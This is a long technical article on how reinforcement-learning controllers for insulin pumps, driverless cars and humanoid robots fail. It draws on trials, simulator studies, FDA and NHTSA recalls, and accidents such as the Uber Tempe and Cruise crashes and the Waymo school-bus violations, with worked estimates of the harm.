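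Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report a randomised crossover study in which model predictive control kept glucose in range 74.4 per cent of the time, against 63.7 per cent for PID. Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly. But the design of the whole product also matters. In a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials that they cite, the PID-based MiniMed 780G had the highest time in range of the hybrid systems compared. *Closed-loop therapy* reports that more than 100,000 people using the 780G in daily life averaged 72 per cent of the time in range and 2 per cent (about 29 minutes a day) below it. A learned controller would have to improve on these figures to be worth any added risk.

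At least one neural network has controlled insulin delivery in people. In a small crossover trial, it achieved 86.1 per cent time in range, compared with 87.5 per cent for an established model predictive controller, and needed one-sixth of the computation. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues take this as a sign that machine learning may first help run proven control methods with less computation. They do not say the network was trained with reinforcement learning.

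### Reinforcement learning in simulated patients

Reinforcement learning is attractive here partly because it might remove the need to announce meals. Zhao and colleagues built a controller that works without announcements and tested it in Simglucose, a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, where its median time in range was 87.45 per cent. They report less hypoglycaemia than with the comparison methods, and no severe hypoglycaemia. The result is encouraging, but it isn't comparable with the 72 per cent for 780G users, which came from people eating real meals and using real equipment in their daily lives.

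Zhao and colleagues trained the controller with PPO, but in their first experiments the original algorithm had trouble converging on a good policy. They made ten changes, one of which directly affects the risk of an extreme dose. PPO normally draws each action from a bell curve, which extends beyond the allowed doses, and the software moves any draw outside the range to the nearest limit. If the curve is centred at 80 per cent of the largest dose and has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, about 16 per cent of draws become the largest dose. The researchers replaced the bell curve with a beta distribution, which stays within the allowed range.

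Zhao and colleagues also made the reward always positive, so that the agent had nothing to gain by ending an episode early. Fox and colleagues had used a large penalty to prevent this. The two groups aimed for different glucose levels. Zhao and colleagues used a risk index that is lowest at about 112.5 mg/dL, while the score that Fox and colleagues used is lowest near 139 mg/dL. If a patient's glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin, about one excess unit would bring it from 112.5 to 70 mg/dL, and about 1.7 would bring it there from 139.

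After the policy chooses a dose, a separate safety module, a kind of shield, checks the current glucose and its trend and can change the dose. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) also limits a learned controller and combines it with model predictive control.

Other recent projects are at a similar or earlier stage. The systematic review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) describes one controller that its developers tested on virtual patients with unannounced meals, and another that detects a meal and then chooses the dose. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) set out to develop a system that recommends doses from sensor data.

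Researchers can also train a policy on hospital records, without experimenting on anyone. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) used records from 5,228 patients. On 920 others, the policy's average estimated reward was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. In an external set of 649 patients, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, so the advantage shrank by about 70 per cent. The policy's rewards are estimates of what would have happened, because the patients received the doses their clinicians chose.

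### The 16-patient trial

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which a learned policy recommended insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes, a condition in which the body makes too little insulin or responds poorly to it. The patients received insulin by injection, and doctors decided whether to follow each recommendation.

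Wang and colleagues first trained a network to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to treatment, using records of 119,941 treatment days from 12,981 hospital patients. The policy then learned by trial and error on this model. They also trained the policy to imitate clinicians' doses, which kept its recommendations within a reasonable range. The patient model was imprecise, with glucose predictions off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L, or about 38 mg/dL, on test patients.

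Before the trial, the researchers compared the doses chosen by the policy and by 15 doctors with an expert panel's recommendations for 40 past cases. The policy's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience, and 0.95 for senior doctors. In a further study with 20 patients, endocrinologists judged the policy's recommendations at the bedside.

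The trial itself had 16 hospital patients, lasted five days and had no control group. Doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (finger-prick) | 11.1 mmol/L (about 200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (about 155 mg/dL) |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L (250 mg/dL) | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) | 1.2% | 1.3% |

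Glucose control improved considerably, with almost no change in the time patients spent with low glucose. No patient had hypoglycaemia that needed clinical intervention, or high glucose with ketosis. But the patients had been admitted to hospital to get their glucose under control and ate hospital meals, so some of the improvement would probably have happened under ordinary care. Without a control group, nobody can say how much. The doctors also rejected about one recommendation in ten, so the trial tested the policy and the doctors together. It covered only about 80 patient-days, too few to say much about rare harms.

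A pump controller for type 1 diabetes would be a much harder test. It would make as many as 288 decisions a day with no doctor checking them, for a patient whose body may produce no insulin.

A later trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), did have a control group. Patients with type 2 diabetes were randomly assigned to doses guided by an AI system or by physicians, and were not told which group they were in. The system used finger-prick readings taken before meals and at bedtime, so it too differs from a pump that doses every few minutes. The trial is a better model for testing AI dosing advice, but it is not clear evidence about reinforcement learning, because an AI dosing system can use other methods. In their September 2026 review, Al-Dhaleai and colleagues still list safety validation and long-term clinical evidence among the major barriers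 to learned insulin controllers.

### False low readings

The three recorded failures below occurred in ordinary products, through faults in a sensor, an alarm and a pump's tubing. None was caused by a learned policy. The FDA put all three in its most serious class of recall. Its counts of injuries associated with each fault come from the manufacturers. They do not include the rate of injury per user, so they cannot show which device was the most dangerous.

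Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings below the patient's true glucose. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA says false low readings over a long period may lead people to eat too many carbohydrates, or to skip or delay insulin.

An automated controller would dose on a wrong glucose reading without anyone deciding to. Suppose a sensor always reads 70 mg/dL too low and the target is 120 mg/dL. A controller that works perfectly will hold the reading at 120 and the patient's true glucose at 190. If the sensor reads 70 too high instead, the controller will hold true glucose at 50, which is dangerously low. Better training cannot fix this if the controller has no other information about the patient's glucose.

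A shield that uses the same sensor as the policy is vulnerable to the same sensor errors. The safety module that Zhao and colleagues added uses current glucose and its trend, so a false low could lead both the policy and the module to withhold insulin from a patient who needs it. The FDA advised patients to check with a blood glucose meter when readings do not match their symptoms. A controller could prompt the user to do this, but the user would have to be awake and willing.

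### False alarms that stop the pump

In the Tandem Mobi recall, a safety feature caused the harm. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some pumps raised an alarm for blocked insulin flow when nothing was blocked, then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Repeated false alarms could leave a patient short of insulin. Ticong (2026), in *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall*, reports 1,248 serious injuries, with no deaths reported as of 28 October 2026. An earlier FDA notice concerned a different fault, in which Mobi pumps wrongly detected a motor failure.

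Suspending insulin is an obvious fallback for a learned controller. It is the right response when glucose is low and falling, but it becomes harmful when the alarm is wrong or the suspension lasts too long. If the patient in the overdose example also needs one unit an hour as background insulin, a four-hour suspension would leave them 4 units short. By the same arithmetic, glucose would eventually rise by about 160, from 120 to 280. If the pump stayed off overnight, the shortfall would be twice as large and ketoacidosis would become a real danger.

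A shield for insulin is hard to design because a more sensitive alarm catches more overdoses but also stops insulin more often when nothing is wrong. Designers therefore have to count missed insulin as a harm and decide when delivery should resume if the user does not respond.

### Insulin that never reaches the body

Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, recalled some Omnipod 5 pods in March 2026 because of small tears in the internal tubing. Insulin could leak inside the pod, leaving the patient with less than the controller had ordered. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* lists 476 serious injuries and no deaths as of 17 April. In some cases no alarm sounded. According to another FDA record, one of the alerts responds to the limits of automated delivery and does not detect the leak.

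A separate recall in May covered tears in the tube just above the skin. For that fault, the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice on several Omnipod models lists 24 serious injuries and no deaths as of 20 May.

When insulin leaks, the patient gets less than the dose the controller set. If half of a 2-unit correction leaks away, glucose falls by 40 mg/dL instead of the predicted 80. A controller that tracks past doses may then give smaller doses because it counts insulin the patient never received.

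A controller that kept learning during use could make a more dangerous mistake. If a faulty pod delivered only part of each dose, the controller might wrongly estimate that one unit now lowers this patient's glucose by only 20. If glucose reached 200 after the patient switched to a working pod, the controller would give 4 units to lower it by 80. The body would receive all 4 units, and glucose would fall toward 40, as in the overdose from repeated corrections. This hypothetical example shows why a controller should not treat every weak response to insulin as a change in the patient.

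### Faults in the dosing software

Conventional dosing software has also failed. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in which Control-IQ+ could misjudge the glucose trend after a gap in the sensor data if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. This could lead to too much or too little insulin. The Mobi record covers only 85 pumps. A larger recall in August 2025 involved 122,958 units of two Tandem pumps, according to RegDataLab (2025), a database of regulatory records. A software defect could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose when the pump was paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor, with a risk of hypoglycaemia.

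Engineers could describe the first defect precisely as an error in how the software filled sensor gaps above a certain glucose level. To find a similar error in a neural network, they would have to test the policy on sensor gaps at many glucose levels.

Tandem's instructions for that defect also suggest a better fallback than stopping insulin. The company told users to turn off Control-IQ+ and keep using the pump, which would then deliver insulin at the rates already programmed for that patient. A learned controller could also switch to programmed rates when its sensor data were missing or doubtful. But this would be the wrong choice for a patient whose glucose was already low, and it would not help if the tubing leaked.

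## What happens when a driving system fails?

Reinforcement learning is more established in driving than in insulin delivery. Research groups often use it as the last stage of training a driving policy, and both Waymo and Tesla have described a role for it in developing their systems. Official accounts of the best-known failures on the road either identify causes other than reinforcement learning or do not determine the cause.

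### Imitation first, then reward

Learning to drive from scratch causes many crashes, so developers usually begin with imitation learning, which uses no reward. They train the network on recordings from a car's cameras to reproduce the path the driver took next.

The recordings come from people who mostly drove well, so they contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb and recovering. After the policy makes a small error, its input is a view that hardly appears in its training data, and its next error may be larger. Imitation also treats the recorded path as the only right one, although several others would often have been safe.

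A second stage of training can address both problems by letting the policy drive in a simulator and rewarding it based on the results. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLEAR* at Qualcomm, a chip maker. They first trained a network to imitate about 3.1 million samples of expert driving. They then froze it and used PPO to train a small additional policy that corrects the network's plans by shifting the path sideways at four points ahead of the car and changing the target speed. This policy trained in 64 parallel copies of CARLA, a driving simulator in which each action changes what the car sees next, and collected 100 million samples in about six days.

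The reward at each step was

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t - P$$

where $RC_t$ measures progress along the route, each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for lesser faults, and $P$ is a penalty for serious ones, such as a collision or running a red light. A serious fault also ends the episode.

The imitating network successfully finished none of the 36 simulated routes, which were one to two kilometres long. With the corrections, the success rate rose to 25 per cent (nine routes), and the average share of a route completed rose from 21 to 47 per cent. The routes contain many deliberately dangerous situations, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary driving, but they show how far imitation alone can fall short when errors accumulate.

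The improvement was uneven. Shi and colleagues also compared their system with SimLingo, an imitation-only system, on a second set of 220 short routes. The version of CLEAR built on the same language model as SimLingo scored higher at giving way (69.0 against 53.3 per cent) and overtaking (66.0 against 57.0). But it scored lower at emergency braking (83.4 against 88.3) and much lower at obeying traffic signs (67.9 against 82.5). The overall success rates were almost equal, at 68.2 and 67.3 per cent, so a team that looked only at those would miss CLEAR's weaker performance on signs.

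### Qwen-Drive-1.0

A simulator that reacts to the car takes a lot of computing power to run, so some developers calculate the reward from recorded scenes. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes this approach in detail and includes a later test in a reactive simulator. The system combines a model that processes images and text with a planning network of about 1.1 billion weights. It receives images from three forward-facing cameras at four moments half a second apart, along with the car's recent movement and a navigation instruction. It outputs a path of 50 points covering the next five seconds.

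The planning network first learned to imitate about 2.83 million recorded samples. In the reinforcement learning stage, it proposed eight paths for each scene, and the software scored each one. Training then made the better paths more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of path $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

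Dividing by the standard deviation keeps training stable, but it removes information about how bad a path was. If seven paths earn the same reward and the eighth earns less, the eighth gets an advantage of $A = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$, whether it earned slightly less or far less. In such a group, a path that hits someone can produce the same correction as one that is a little slow, and a larger crash penalty would make no difference.

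The rewards came from three collections of recordings. In one, NAVSIM, the score multiplies a rating for progress, comfort and time to collision by separate factors for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, so good progress cannot offset a serious failure on either factor. But the policy plans only once per scene, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The policy cannot learn from NAVSIM how a driver behind would respond to sudden braking, or how its own small errors build up.

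The Qwen Team then tested the planner in 916 scenarios in AlpaSim, a simulator that repeatedly runs the planner to get a new plan and redraws the camera view as the car moves. The table shows the results for the planner before and after reinforcement learning, and for three other systems in the same test. A close encounter is when the car comes very near another object, and an at-fault encounter is one that the car caused.

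| Planner | Off-road | At-fault close encounters | All close encounters | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive, imitation only | 24% | 12% | 38% | 54% |
| Qwen-Drive, after reinforcement learning | 12% | 11% | 41% | 48% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 17% | 6% | 19% | 67% |
| DriveWAM | 8% | 5% | 56% | 35% |
| SimWAM | 19% | 22% | 35% | 62% |

Reinforcement learning halved the off-road rate, but the car also made less progress, which gave it less opportunity to leave the road. Dividing each rate by progress roughly corrects for this. The corrected off-road rate fell from 0.44 to 0.25, a drop of 44 per cent, so shorter journeys explain only a small part of the improvement. The corrected rate of at-fault close encounters hardly changed (0.22 before and 0.23 after), and the corrected rate of all close encounters rose by about a fifth.

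DriveWAM has the lowest off-road and at-fault rates in the table partly because it often stayed still or moved only briefly. It also had the most close encounters overall, because a nearly stationary car is exposed to the traffic behind it. These results show that stopping, the obvious fallback action for a car, carries its own risks.

The gains also shrank on unfamiliar scenes. In a separate test based on human ratings of driving plans, reinforcement learning raised the score from 7.95 to 8.45 on scenes whose ratings had supplied part of the reward, above the human drivers' reference score of 8.13. On scenes held back from training, the score rose only from 7.78 to 7.91. The Qwen Team attributes the 8.45 score to fitting the training scenes and does not claim that the planner drives better than people.

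### What the companies say about their own cars

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, has published research on this two-stage method. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded urban driving. Adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by over 38 per cent in the hardest simulated scenarios. In a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, Waymo said it trains its driving software partly through reinforcement learning in simulation.

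Tesla has described similar plans. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its self-driving work, presented a learned simulator that generates camera video in response to the car's actions, and named large-scale reinforcement learning as one of its uses. Wayve, a British company, had already trained a real car with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a small electric car to follow a 250-metre stretch of road. A safety driver took over whenever the car went wrong, and the reward was the distance it covered before each takeover.

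Outsiders cannot learn from these statements which decisions in a production car depend on reinforcement learning. A company may use it for the whole driving policy, for one component or only in experiments. Investigators' reports are also of limited help because they usually describe what the software did and seldom how its developers trained it.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In a 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

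| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Changed the classification several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Found that it could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

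The software detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. But each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, though this is common on city streets, so the software had no suitable prediction for it.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the software often detected dangers that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would have been hazardous. During the delay, the software held back its emergency response while it checked the danger or the operator took over. The cost of that second is easy to estimate. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.2 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop, its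 speed on reaching her would have been

$$\sqrt{19.2^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 7.8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 17 mph. The car actually hit her at 39 mph. The estimate ignores the time the brakes need to build up force, so the real speed would have been somewhat higher than 17 mph.

The delay was safe only if the operator acted during it, and the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, which removed an independent safeguard. The NTSB did not attribute any part of the crash to reinforcement learning. Engineers had written the delay as a rule, and it would have applied to a learned policy too.

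### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and published the firm's findings in January 2024. The software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the taxi. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but a car that has run someone over must stay where it is. The woman's legs were in view of one of the taxi's cameras throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not keep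 track of her.

The fallback action caused further injury. Cruise's software pulled the car over as designed, but it had misidentified what had happened. The false alarms in insulin pumps were similar, since suspending insulin is also the right response to a different situation. No single action is safe for a car after every collision, so a shield that replaces the policy's action must also identify the situation correctly. Sensors and software are less reliable right after a crash, when the car may be damaged and a person may be somewhere the designers did not expect.

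In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. The recall report attributes the failure to the collision detection subsystem and does not mention reinforcement learning. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A large fleet would encounter such a collision, though few test programmes would. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, such a collision would happen once every 5 to 50 weeks.

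### The Tesla crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential road in Katy, near Houston, at high speed and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had been using the car's automated driving feature, so early reports treated the crash as a possible failure of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported three days after the crash that the system's role was unclear.

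NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account from 15 July, reports that the car's data showed the driver had engaged the system but manually overrode it before the crash. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that he had pressed the accelerator pedal all the way down, and that the car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it struck the house. Police had arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by the middle of the month. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA was also investigating.

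This evidence does not establish that the driving system failed, and no official finding links the crash to reinforcement learning. The pedal data do not show why the driver accelerated, so investigators may still find that the design of the system or its controls contributed. The case also shows a weakness of any safety method that checks only the policy's actions. A shield could stop the policy from driving at 70 mph on a residential road, but it would have no effect when the driver overrides the policy by pressing the accelerator. Applying the same speed limit to the driver would prevent this, but it would also stop a driver from accelerating out of danger that the software had not detected.

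NHTSA has other inquiries into the system itself. In March 2026 it escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over concerns that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. Another, opened in late 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the system. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

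### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out while it picks up or drops off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

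The software included a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no known problems of this kind until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released new software that used a different method to predict what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the way. The change to one component had made an older rule in another dangerous. The filing does not explain how Waymo trained the prediction method, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning was involved.

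Waymo's account of what followed is fairly detailed:

- In mid-September 2025, Waymo deployed the new software widely.
- On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.
- In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all the affected cars.
- On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which by then already had the update.

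Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo, which also mentions the district's request that Waymo stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that, according to the district, five of the violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which offered reassurance about its updates. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars without it.

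On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

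The original defect made the car misjudge whether it was in the way. In January, the car correctly stopped and asked for help, but the human assistant gave the wrong answer. Waymo's update could have completely fixed the first problem without affecting the second. Asking a person is another kind of fallback, and here it failed even though the assistant had time to answer. A safer rule might keep the car stationary until its own sensors also detected that the stop arms had retracted, though the car would sometimes wait unnecessarily when the sensors were wrong.

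In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo finished updating its cars, according to the Reuters report *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

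The regulator's finding shows that the problem continued, but the update may still have had an effect. The defective software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the update could be much longer. In an invented example, if cars had passed ten buses a month for two months and then two a month for the next twelve, 24 of the 44 incidents would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80 per cent. The real total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo's figure has a similar weakness, because a citation requires someone to record the incident and report it, and schools close for the summer.

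The useful measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drove past, before and after the update. Waymo could estimate this from its cars' recordings. Its engineers had validated the update before releasing it, but validation covers only the situations they thought to include. A test built around the original defect would check whether the car moved off to avoid blocking a bus, but would miss the possibility that a remote assistant might give the wrong answer.

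A learned policy would need the same check after retraining, for an additional reason. Engineers can sometimes confine a change in conventional software to one rule, but training a network to behave better around school buses may also change how it responds to ordinary buses, fire engines or red lights. The lower score for traffic signs in the *CLEAR* comparison shows why a team should retest each skill after tuning a policy by reward.

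### Floods and closed roads

Other Waymo recalls concern situations that cars meet only occasionally. A 2026 NHTSA notice describes cars that might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it, which could cause a loss of control. Another covers software that might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Standing water and construction zones change from day to day, and a map or a set of recordings may not include them.

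Waymo had no final fix for either problem when the regulator issued the notices. In the meantime, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps to deal with flooding, and it restricted freeway driving to deal with construction zones. These restrictions reduce the danger without requiring the software to handle the situation correctly, so a company can apply them quickly. But they make the service less useful, and the weather limits help only if Waymo recognises the risk of flooding before a car reaches the water.

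## What happens when a robot's learned controller fails?

A humanoid robot falls over unless a controller keeps adjusting its joints, whereas a driverless car can brake and stay upright when its software stops working. In many recent humanoids, the controller is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy can therefore cause harm by moving the robot wrongly or by failing to hold it up.

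### From simulation to joint targets

Falls damage robots and waste time, so developers usually train walking policies in simulation and then copy them to the hardware. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) describes one such policy, for a 27-joint humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The policy was trained with PPO in 4,096 simulated copies at once, for about 300 million steps in total. At 50 steps per second, that is about 70 days of walking, or about 24 minutes per copy. The reward favoured matching a commanded velocity, and the training also constrained contacts, joint limits and gait.

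*SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes a similar set-up for the smaller Unitree G1. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. It outputs a target position for each of 29 joints fifty times a second.

A simpler controller turns each target into a motor torque. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{des}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $q^{\text{des}}$ is the target position, $q$ and $\dot{q}$ are the joint's actual position and speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed constants. The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second damps the movement. Suppose $K_p$ is 100 newton-metres per radian and a person's body blocks an arm half a radian short of its target. The motor then pushes with 50 newton-metres, which is about 170 newtons at a point 30 cm from the joint, and keeps pushing until the policy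 changes the target. The software caps the torque, but at the limit of the hardware, which may be more than a person can safely withstand.

*From Language to Locomotion* (2025) reports that on a real G1 robot, the policy ran 50 times a second, the low-level controller ran 500 times a second, and each command took 18 to 30 milliseconds to arrive. A command could therefore be more than one policy step (20 milliseconds) old when it took effect.

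The policy in *HumanoidNDM* receives the robot's joint positions and speeds, the direction of gravity, the body's rotation, its own last action and the movement it is supposed to follow. None of these inputs shows whether someone is standing nearby.

### Contact, falls and dropped loads

A robot can kill a person just by hitting them, even if its controller has no fault. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 accident in which a worker entered an industrial robot's area while the robot was running. The arm came down on his head and pushed it onto a fixture with a sharp probe. Nothing in the account suggests that the arm used a learned policy.

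A humanoid adds the danger of its own falling weight. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, gives the Unitree H1's height as 5.9 feet (1.8 metres) and its mass as 47 kg. If its centre of mass drops from about 0.9 metres when standing to 0.1 metres when lying down, the fall releases

$$E = mgh = 47 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 370 \text{ joules}$$

This is as much energy as a 5 kg weight gains falling 7.5 metres. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at $\sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.8} \approx 7.3$ metres per second, or 16 mph.

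The force depends on how far the surfaces compress. If all 370 joules went into one contact that compressed by 5 cm, the average force would be $370/0.05 = 7{,}400$ newtons, about 16 times the robot's weight. The force on a person would normally be lower, because the robot's joints bend and the ground absorbs part of the energy. But even a fraction of it could badly hurt a child or someone lying on the floor.

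Padding reduces the peak load by spreading it out. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that padding lowered the median impact pressure from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals in real falls of a PM01 humanoid that had slipped, tripped or lost power. Developers can also train the robot to protect itself as it falls. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a policy that turns the body and puts out an arm to protect the head and hands, and reports lower impact forces in more than 5,000 simulated falls. Both projects measured loads on the robot. Reducing those loads may not make a fall safer for people nearby, because an arm put out to protect the robot's head could hit a bystander.

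Dropped loads are a smaller hazard but a likely one in warehouses. A 10 kg box that falls one metre lands with about 98 joules of energy, roughly a quarter that of the falling H1.

### Accidents with humanoid robots

On 12 November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, China. She was there on a kindergarten trip to watch it perform. According to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a Chinese news report, she lost four teeth, two of them during later treatment. Her mother, who watched the security footage, said the robot took two steps forward, raised its leg and spun while the girl stood still.

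The museum said the operator was at fault for misjudging the safe distance and making an error at the controls. The mother said there was no barrier, and that nobody had given her the operator's training records, the robot's logs or an investigation report. The company that ran the show confirmed that Unitree made the robot, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026).

Operator error is a plausible cause, but without the logs outsiders cannot rule out a software fault. The reports also do not establish that reinforcement learning produced the kick. If it did, the policy may have worked as its developers intended. A policy with the inputs that *HumanoidNDM* lists would perform the same kick whether or not a child was in front of it, so more training on the same inputs could not have prevented the injury. A barrier could have prevented it, as could a separate sensor that blocked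 large movements near people.

A second case points more directly to a learned controller. In July 2025, a video showed an H1 thrashing while hanging from a crane, until the apparatus crashed down and narrowly missed the technicians. Ngo reports that its handler, Cix Liv of the robot-combat company REK, said the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Nobody has independently verified the clip, and Liv had asked viewers to make it go viral, so some suspected a publicity stunt.

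The explanation is mechanically plausible because a policy that learned to balance on the ground corrects its tilt by pushing against the floor. When the robot is hanging, the same movements do not correct the tilt, so the policy may repeat them or make larger ones. New Atlas reports a similar explanation for an earlier video from May 2025 of an H1 flailing on a tether in a Chinese factory. Engineers switched that robot off before it injured anyone, according to heise online's *Malfunction*. They could do so safely because a frame was holding it up.

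Other accidents happened without a frame. Landymore, a writer for the news site Futurism, describes a G1 that lost its balance at a show and kept thrashing on the ground. It bloodied the nose of a man, apparently its operator, who had tried to catch it. In June 2026, a robot kicked a boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, there were no clear barriers, and the cause of the kick was not established.

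### How often learned controllers fall

These accidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many hours such robots spend near people. Researchers can measure failure rates in simulation. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) tested a walking policy in 1,024 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, and the robot fell in 21 of them, or 2.1 per cent. On a harder task, walking quickly through a series of targets, it fell in 4.2 per cent of runs.

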